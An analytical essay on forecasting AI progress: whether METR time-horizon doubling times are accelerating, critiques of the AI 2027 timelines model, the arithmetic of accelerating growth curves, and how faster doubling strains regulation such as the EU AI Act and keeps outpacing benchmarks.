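METR had separately tested an early version of one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026). METR based this judgment mainly on the model's performance on a task that involves training a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. The high AECI scores therefore probably reflect a real improvement.

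But the data also fit a jump combined with a steeper slope. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to affect research raised the ratio to 1.69. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's central estimate.

The two readings differ less about the current pace than these ratios suggest. dprkay puts the recent Mythos trend at 27 to 29 points a year, and METR's line rises by 29. They differ mainly about how much of the past year's gain came from a one-off improvement. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently doubled it, which would mean the doubling time was still shrinking.

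The error bars are wide enough that dprkay also considers a single straight line possible. Todd raised a similar concern earlier in 2026 about an apparent jump on agentic tasks, in which an AI works through many steps by itself. The jump was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused it. Results from more models will help distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, because a jump matters less with each new point, while a steeper slope keeps widening the gap from the earlier trend.

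### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Progress on benchmarks might accelerate even if AI's usefulness at work doesn't. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. He used the 80% horizon, the length of task on which a system succeeds four times out of five.

Naam first estimated METR-style horizons from each model's ECI score. These estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. An estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

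The comparison between the same models is more convincing. The 26.7-hour estimate is well beyond the length at which METR considers its January tasks reliable, and Naam had to convert it from a different index. METR also warns that its 80% horizons aren't independent of its 50% ones, because one simple curve produces both. A model that improves at tasks it usually fails can get a lower 80% horizon.

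Part of the gap also comes from differences in the tasks and in the people who are timed. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human times come from people without background knowledge. Work inside a company is messier, and employees who know the project may do it faster. These differences could make horizons measured on company work much shorter without affecting how fast they grow.

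Naam claims that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the gap between the two is widening, and the doubling time for real research work is longer than METR's chart shows.

#### Comparing Naam's claim with OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) supports Naam about the level. In October, the company's agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, while METR was already measuring horizons of many hours.

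The same report gives less support to the claim of slow growth, because the success rate on those tasks had been 23% in March. A doubling time can be roughly calculated from the rise since then. By Naam's figure, OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, or odds of 4 to 1. For tasks of about three hours, the odds are 0.85 to 1, so they fall by a factor of 4.7 over nearly four doublings in task length.

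Between March and October, the odds of success on the longer tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85. On the same curve, that equals about 2.6 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every 2.7 months. If the true curve is twice as steep, the doubling time is 5.4 months. METR's latest trend falls between these two estimates, and both are shorter than the earlier doubling time of seven months.

This calculation assumes that the curve kept its shape and that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents similar tasks in both months. The researchers may have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. They may also have learned which tasks suit the agents. Success rates varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could easily change the average.

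Naam and OpenAI's figures can both be right if success rose faster on long tasks than on short ones. The 50% horizon would then grow quickly while the 80% horizon grew more slowly. A system that often completes a three-hour task may still fail too many 15-minute ones to work unsupervised.

Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and their 80% horizon on the possible tasks would be about 30 minutes instead of 12. That would explain only part of the 33-fold gap.

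#### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update supports the idea that progress is uneven. It added more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement about AI research. In one task, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

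Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. If reinforcement learning caused the faster trend in 2024, the doubling time probably fell most for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure best.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

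These results don't contradict the measured speed-up, since a system can improve quickly and still fall short. They also can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly, because estimating a doubling time requires scores from several generations of models on the same tasks.

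## How much forecasts change when the growth curve changes

Since the data rarely show which curve a technology is on, it would be convenient if the choice made little difference to forecasts. A short argument says that it often doesn't:

1. Over a short period, all the curves that fit the same recent doubling times give nearly the same forecast.
2. Many decisions depend only on what happens over a short period.
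3. For those decisions, the exact curve therefore matters less than the doubling time.

The first premise is partly arithmetic, so we can test it on the example curves. The result depends on what counts as a short period.

### Three years ahead and four

All three accelerating curves have a doubling time of 12 months at year 0 and 6 months at year 2. The table continues them for two more years from a starting level of 1. It also includes two simpler forecasts, one that keeps the 12-month doubling time and one that switches to 6 months at year 2 and stays there.

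| Forecast | Doublings by year 3 | Level at year 3 | Doublings by year 4 | Level at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months throughout | 3 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months from year 2 | about 5 | 27–32 | about 7 | 109–128 |
| Linearly rising rate | 5.25 | 38 | 8 | 256 |
| Exponentially rising rate | 5.28 | 39 | 8.7 | 403 |
| Hyperbolic | 5.55 | 47 | no limit | infinite |

For a year-3 forecast, an up-to-date doubling time matters more than the choice among accelerating curves, which differ by a factor of only about 1.2 at that point. A forecaster who still used the 12-month doubling time would predict about a fifth of the actual value. One who remeasured the doubling time at year 2 and held it constant would be 16% too low if the growth rate was rising linearly, 24% if it was rising exponentially and 41% if growth was hyperbolic.

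A year later the premise fails, because the hyperbola has reached infinity and the other two curves differ by a factor of 1.6. By then, a forecast that holds the doubling time at 6 months is too low by a factor of two to three, even compared with the curves that stay finite. The error grows quickly because the number of missed doublings rises roughly with the square of the time ahead. If the growth rate rises linearly, the forecast misses a quarter of a doubling after one year and a whole doubling after two.

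How far the curves separate depends on the number of doublings a forecast covers rather than the number of years. At year 2 the doubling time is six months, so a one-year forecast covers two of the current doubling times and a two-year forecast covers four. If the doubling time were six years, the curves would take 12 and 24 years to separate by the same amounts. AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's latest estimate, so four doublings take about 14 months. The acceleration in this example is sharp, and the curves would separate more slowly if it were gentler.

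The choice of curve also affects forecasts of level more than forecasts of date when the target is near. At year 4 the hyperbola is infinite and the other two curves are still finite, but the dates on which the three reach 256 are close, at 4.0 years with a linearly rising rate, 3.8 with an exponentially rising one and 3.5 on the hyperbola. This is because a steep curve passes through a wide range of levels in a short time. The dates are further apart for a distant target. A millionfold improvement takes 7.2, 6.0 and 4.0 years respectively.

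### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The main counterexample to the argument comes from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. One of its supporting documents, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* began with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave a 40–45% probability to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and most of the remaining probability to a constant doubling time.

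The 10% rule forces a finite date. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the last, the total is

S = T + rT + r²T + r³T + …

Multiplying by r gives the same series without its first term, so S − rS = T and

S = T/(1 − r).

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. If those months start in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The curve is a hyperbola like the one in the running example.

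The formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the target. The computational physicist who writes as titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. A forecaster could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years for a superhuman coder, and still forecast one before the end of 2029. titotal also reported that when a Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved only to 2035.

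titotal accepted that the infinite value didn't necessarily make the curve invalid, since the model stopped using it once AI reached the required horizon. The more serious problem was that little evidence supported this curve over others. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, one following the AI 2027 rule and one with a linearly rising growth rate. The fits were almost indistinguishable. Continued to 2030, the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

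The original model set the reduction at exactly 10%, which was also a guess. titotal noticed that the caption on a widely shared AI 2027 graph gave 15%. With the same first doubling, a 15% reduction makes the curve reach infinity in 30 months rather than 45.

#### The authors' reply

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the past data, but defended its own mainly on conceptual grounds. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, though this depends on how the horizon is defined. It also argued that very long tasks rely on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should require less additional learning than extending it from one minute to two.

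The reply answers the nanosecond example well. The example changes only the starting horizon, but the forecast assumes that doublings get easier as the horizon grows. An AI with a much shorter horizon should therefore also start with a much longer doubling time. A 15-nanosecond horizon is about 36 doublings behind a 15-minute one, so under the 10% rule its doubling time would be about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite in about 163 years.

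The remaining guess is how quickly doublings get easier. Lifland later estimated the relative difficulty of different tasks without looking at what the estimates implied for the model. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. A single percentage can't match both, and Lifland didn't consider the estimates strong evidence.

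Even the runs labelled "exponential" sped up, because the model included the assumption that better AI would accelerate AI research. A coding error exaggerated this effect. In one example, research halfway to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast as normal, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. Correcting the error delayed the median arrival date of a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections and improvements together moved that date from August 2027 to November 2029, and reduced the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

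In an earlier revision, in May 2025, accounting better for diminishing returns to research delayed Lifland's median by 13 months. Changing when the superexponential curve was likely to begin added five months, and allowing for uncertainty in the 10% figure added one. The median already mixed several curves, so these delays don't measure how much the forecasts from each curve differ.

### Why the distance to the target matters

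METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports a much larger effect. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, one parameter sets how much less progress each doubling of the time horizon requires than the last. Changing it alone could move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

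A likely reason for the 21-year range is that forecasts of this kind assume investment in computing slows around 2030. If progress is just short of the target when the slowdown begins, the rest takes much longer, so a modest difference in the growth curve can cause a long delay.

The team has since made its forecasts depend less on the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20, and that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months. The uplift minus one therefore had to rise from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

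The next table applies the 10% rule to this forecast and to the two thresholds in the original AI 2027 model. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland thought it needed ten years. The figures leave out any extra speed-up from AI research and the model's other adjustments.

| Target | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Difference |
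|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift of 20 | 4.2 | 21 months | 18 months | 3 months |
| Horizon of 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months | 16 months |
| Horizon of 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 36 months |

The choice of growth curve changes the forecast date by three months when four doublings remain and by three years when 16 remain. With four remaining, an error in the doubling time would matter more. Surveys of Anthropic staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of five, which would bring the date forward by about six months.

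The table also shows why the two forecasters could disagree so much about the threshold and still reach similar dates. A ten-year horizon is 80 times as long as a 1.5-month one, but on the accelerating curve it is reached only eight months later. On such a curve, the forecast date depends less on the threshold and more on the assumed acceleration.

METR's own simple model excludes superexponential growth in time horizons. It forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, starting from an estimated 25–50% in January 2026, and its median date for reaching 99% is in 2032. That date depends most on how quickly research gets harder and how much additional automation a given improvement in AI brings. A forecast can therefore give a fairly early date without an accelerating horizon, depending on how it defines the distance to the target.

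### A year of results that fit several curves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model in which AI progressed as fast as in the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. titotal had already objected that the graph didn't come from the model. The forecast therefore looked accurate or much too fast depending on which curve the measurements were compared with.

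The match with the model is weak evidence for its accelerating curve. Over the first nine months, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives a 4-fold increase, while the 10% rule gives a 4.3-fold increase. No time-horizon measurement could detect that difference, so accuracy in the first year is little reason to trust the longer forecast.

For April 2026, 13 months after the start, the constant doubling time gives an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours and the 10% rule gives 2.4 hours. According to Todd's later scoring, the actual horizon had already reached three hours. The two forecasts were closer to each other than the constant one was to the result, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and 80% horizons are uncertain.

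Across all its quantitative predictions, AI 2027 overestimated how fast AI would progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July. By August the team's estimate was 70–90%.

### Differently shaped forecasts in November 2026

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it predicted a smaller speedup of research from AI along the way. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

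METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even the team's fastest model forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They then compared several ways to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

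| Method | How it extends the data | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate | Progress accelerates as AI does more research | February 2027 |
| Skill at choosing research directions | Straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of ECI | Steady rise in the factor each point adds | July or December 2027 |
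| Levels of automation at Anthropic | Recent changes continue | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Exponential | Mid-2028 |

Where two dates appear, they come from different assumptions about the data or the uncertainty. Davidson's simple model also gives a date in 2027, but only if better AI software can keep accelerating its own improvement without more hardware.

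Each method extends a different measure, so the dates don't cleanly test the claim that the curve matters little over short periods, although their spread of about 16 months seems to support it. The straight line even gives an earlier date than the exponential. Its date is only five to seven months later than that of the model with accelerating feedback, and part of that gap comes from the model's higher estimate of AI's current research skill.

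Adding another measurement to the AI Futures Model slowed its forecast. If AI was already multiplying the speed of progress by 1.2 in May, a rise to 1.7 by November is less steep than in the typical run that matches only the November figure. Knowing the speed-up at two dates helps predict the next year better than knowing it at one, even when the growth curve is unknown.

The new evidence changed the forecasts at least as much as the choice of method did. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That is a shift of roughly one to two years for Kokotajlo and probably more than two for Lifland, whose August median for the automated coder, an earlier milestone in their model, was in 2030.

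The methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Several depend on METR's conclusion about Anthropic, and others use Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's wide range, several of the dates would move later together. The team was also encouraged in August when forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder, but all of those forecasts had large revisions three months later.

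Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the team changed its forecast too quickly. Tadepalli cites the role of experimental compute and also points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, whereas Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Going from AI research to virtually every task could be slow if AI needs data from fields where it can't easily practise. A more accurate growth curve for AI research wouldn't settle this disagreement.

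Cotra warns that the shape of the growth curve could matter even within a year. AI's abilities could double many times in that period. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation from Anthropic's current pace leads to superintelligence in less than twelve months, but if it doesn't, the same measurements imply a much later date.

### What past forecasters got wrong

Cotra's own predictions show how an outdated doubling time can spoil a short-term forecast. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, looks back at a forecast made that January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12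 hours, and Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

Even at a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, five hours becomes about 50 in a year, which is already above Cotra's 80th percentile. Reaching 100 hours in that year would take an average doubling time of about 2.8 months, so the revised guess implied a somewhat faster trend.

Cotra also gave a reason why horizons might soon grow faster. Large software projects often consist of smaller tasks that different people can do at the same time. If AI systems can reliably complete two-week tasks and divide a large project among themselves, they might manage projects that would take one person years. Cotra doubts this will work completely, but if it works for many projects, the horizon could rise suddenly, and forecasters could not have predicted the rise from past doubling times.

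A broader set of forecasts shows the same mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

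Some forecasts were far too low. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it eight months earlier. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right. But his estimate that the leading AI companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

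Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also mistakenly treated a rise in benchmark scores from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is closer to one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

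Averaging an old growth rate with a new, faster one can make a forecast much too low within 18 months. Suppose a capability used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. At the new rate it grows about 23-fold in 18 months. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates expects only a 12-fold increase, and one who keeps the old rate expects a 6-fold increase. If each doubling also takes 10% less time than the last, the increase is about 51-fold. Keeping the old rate produces the largest error, but after four or five doublings, the choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time also changes the forecast by more than a factor of two.

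Todd also regrets giving too little weight to further acceleration, so the assumed growth curve contributed to the errors. These forecasts all cover the same period of unusually fast progress, and many of the questions measure related abilities. They show that people were slow to accept a new doubling time during one speed-up. Forecasters who now expect acceleration because of that experience could make the opposite mistake if the next change is a slowdown.

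## What a shorter doubling time does to planning and regulation

Cotra revised a forecast within weeks of seeing new evidence. A legislature or a standards body may need years to respond, and the technology keeps improving in the meantime. How far it improves depends on the doubling time and on the response time, which runs from the moment someone notices a problem to the moment a remedy takes effect. Dividing one by the other gives the number of doublings per response:

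N = R/T

R is the response time and T is the doubling time. The technology's level rises by a factor of 2^N while the institution responds.

AI time horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every 3.6 months, according to the latest estimate by Kinniment and colleagues. The table shows how much they grow during planning and regulatory responses of different lengths.

| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
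|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 100-fold |
| 5 years | 380-fold | 100,000-fold |

Halving the doubling time doubles N, the number of doublings that occur during a process, and so squares the factor by which the technology grows in that time. A team that responds in three months will hardly notice, but over a two-year process the change is about nine times as large as before. The process would have to finish in about a year to bring the change back to 11-fold.

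### A minimum that holds on every accelerating curve

The exact number of doublings during the response is the average growth rate over that period multiplied by R. If the doubling time is constant, this equals R/T. If the doubling time is shrinking, the average rate is higher than today's, so R/T is too low. In the running example, where the doubling time starts at 12 months, R/T gives two doublings in two years, but the actual number is 2.8 on the hyperbolic curve, 2.9 with an exponentially rising rate and 3 with a linearly rising one.

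The shortfall grows with the response time, like the other forecasting errors in the previous section. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, there are 10.4 doublings in two years, a 1,400-fold change. A constant doubling time would give 6.7 doublings, a 100-fold change. A planner who doesn't know the curve can still use R/T as the minimum number of doublings, as long as growth doesn't slow down.

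The size of the change also depends on the measure, since a hundredfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't make it a hundred times as useful or as dangerous.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, advises them to watch the slope of METR's chart more than the current point, arguing that it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. The arithmetic supports this, because at a 3.6-month doubling time the difference equals six weeks of progress. A planner who still assumes a seven-month doubling time makes a much larger mistake over two years. The slope is also more reliable than the current point, as ErnestScribbler found.

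### The pacing problem

People worried about slow institutions long before anyone measured time horizons. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: while a technology is young, society can change it easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

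The doubling time determines how long a government has between when a technology's harms become visible and when the technology becomes hard to control. Suppose the second point comes at 16 times the level of the first, which is four doublings later. With a seven-month doubling time, the government has 28 months, enough for a two-year process. With a 3.6-month doubling time, it has just over 14. Whether growth is exponential or faster makes little difference here, since making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before removes only about two more months.

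The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others later called the gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". In a 2011 book on the subject, Marchant argued that legislatures, agencies and courts were slowing down while technology sped up. If so, N rises both because R is growing and because T is shrinking.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

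A tenfold speedup in technology would raise N because people can't think ten times as fast and many institutions have fixed schedules. If they sped up tenfold too, R and T would shrink together and N wouldn't change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this mismatch with a second comparison, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Dividing T by ten has the same effect on N as multiplying R by ten, so a two-year legislative process would be as slow, relative to the technology, as a twenty-year one is at the old pace.

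They expect AI advisers to help governments decide faster, but not fast enough to remove the problem, so they recommend starting some of the work now, including removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI and designing laws for digital minds. But lawmakers who start early have to guess what they will need to regulate, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.

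### The EU AI Act

The European Commission had to make such a guess when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The law sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety component in a machine. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the later dates in the table. The estimated doublings assume that time horizons doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every 3.6 months after that. The last two rows also assume that this pace continues.

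| Stage | Dates | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to publication | April 2021 to July 2024 | 39 | 6.4 |
| Publication to general application | July 2024 to August 2026 | 25 | 6.9 |
| General application to the first high-risk rules | August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 | 4.4 |
| First high-risk rules to the last | December 2027 to August 2028 | 8 | 2.2 |

The second stage was 14 months shorter than the first but contained slightly more doublings.

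The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Lawmakers were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, so the slow process helped in this case by letting them add such a chapter to the final text. Now that the text is final, a similar surprise would require an amendment.

Fixed numbers in a law go out of date as technology improves. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained two years later with computing power just below the threshold would perform like one that originally needed about nine times as much. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so this number can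 be updated much faster than the rest of the Act.

A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission had asked for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. It covers how AI providers manage quality, and will probably go out of date more slowly than a standard that specifies particular tests.

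The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, but the value of the extra time also matters to someone who wants stricter rules. A 16-month delay spans 2.3 doublings if the doubling time is seven months, and 4.4 if it is 3.6 months. Nothing in this history shows that fast progress in AI caused the delays, but a shorter doubling time makes each month of delay more damaging.

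### Tests that models outgrow

AI tests have the same problem, though they are updated faster. METR published its time-horizon method in March 2025, enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and added much longer tasks in November 2026. Each update came about ten months after the previous version.

The January update at first made METR's estimates more precise. With the old tasks, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate, and the new tasks reduced this to 2.3 times. That improvement was lost when Opus 4.6 came out, with an upper bound 5.5 times its central estimate. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated".

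During a ten-month update, horizons grow 2.7-fold if they double every seven months and about 7-fold if they double every 3.6 months. For the new tasks to last until the next update, they must also cover another ten months of growth. Their designers therefore have to aim for about 7 times the current horizon at the slower pace and 47 times at the faster one. For a horizon of 5.3 hours, like that of Opus 4.5, that means tasks of about 38 or 250 hours.

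A 250-hour task takes a person more than six weeks of full-time work, so measuring how long people take gets slower as AI improves and has to be tested on longer tasks. If AI time horizons ever reach several months of work, timing one person on one task will take longer than the horizon takes to double.

Other tests don't last either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly half no longer distinguished well between models. Older benchmarks were more likely to have this problem. Benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer, but keeping the test data private didn't seem to help.

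Some tests could stay useful for longer without new tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored eight benchmarks and traced much of the saturation to marking each attempt as a pass or a fail. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best systems tied when the pass mark was the median human score, although their contest scores still differed. In another test, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the pass mark did not measure.

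Re-scoring old results is much faster than writing 250-hour tasks, so it shortens the response time where it works. It works best for tasks with a numerical result, such as the speed of a program. It helps less when the question is whether an AI system can finish a long project at all. A regulator whose rules depend on a test of that ability has to wait for the test as well as for the rules.

### Capability or its effects

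All these figures use the doubling time of a capability, which may be the wrong quantity. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a way to speed them up.

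Two of them had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that AI spreads through safety-critical fields decades after it is invented. Felten made an earlier version of the argument in a 2018 post for CITP, writing that decades of faster computing had changed society only gradually and that human health had improved at a rate more like a savings account's than Moore's law.

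If they are right, T should be the doubling time of the effect. Suppose the number of hospitals that use a certain kind of AI doubles every five years. That number rises by about a third during a two-year process, so the hospitals' regulator has plenty of time even if time horizons rise a hundredfold.

Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with much shorter ones inside OpenAI and Google supports the objection. So does a test that Kapoor and colleagues describe, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. But adoption isn't slow everywhere. In Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

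The best reply is that some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. A criminal group can misuse a model as soon as it has access, and AI companies use their own models before anyone outside can. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, compared progress since October 2025 with progress before then. Anyone who relied on it learned of the speed-up about 13 months after it began. At the current pace, time horizons double 3.6 times in that period.

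The reply is more convincing about AI companies than about misuse. Stewart also links to Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, although models had become better at hacking. Attackers may lack other things they need, and defenders can use the same models. But the data cover only a few months, and a count of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

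An AI company can use a new capability almost as soon as it is developed, because it doesn't have to wait for outside customers to adopt it. If that use speeds up the company's research, the doubling time itself can shorten. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously too, and plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research.

The objection is right, though, about most of what regulators do. Someone who oversees medical devices or hiring software should measure how fast their use is growing, and only a regulator concerned with AI companies or misuse needs to know the doubling time of AI capability. The AI Act already partly follows this division. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply 13 months after publication, while those for high-risk uses will apply after 41 to 49 months. If employers and manufacturers adopt AI slowly, postponing the high-risk rules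 does less harm than one would expect from 4.4 doublings.

The lack of standards for general-purpose models is a bigger problem. The Commission hadn't requested any by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

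Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, or defences that limit the damage no matter who has the model. Such defences reduce the need to respond quickly, but only if people build them in advance.

### Decisions that depend on the curve

A minimum number of doublings is enough to show that a process is too slow. Some decisions need more than that.

The way growth accelerates matters more for investments that pay back over decades than for short projects. Suppose a technology has a two-year doubling time that will fall to one year after 20 years. A two-year project starting now spans 1 to 1.05 doublings, whether the growth rate stays constant or follows any of the accelerating curves. A power station planned for 40 years spans 20 doublings if the doubling time never changes, 40 if the growth rate rises linearly and 43 if it rises exponentially. On the hyperbolic curve, the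 formula reaches infinity in year 40. Anyone who builds the station to supply computers has to bet on one of these curves, though a design that allows later changes makes the bet smaller.

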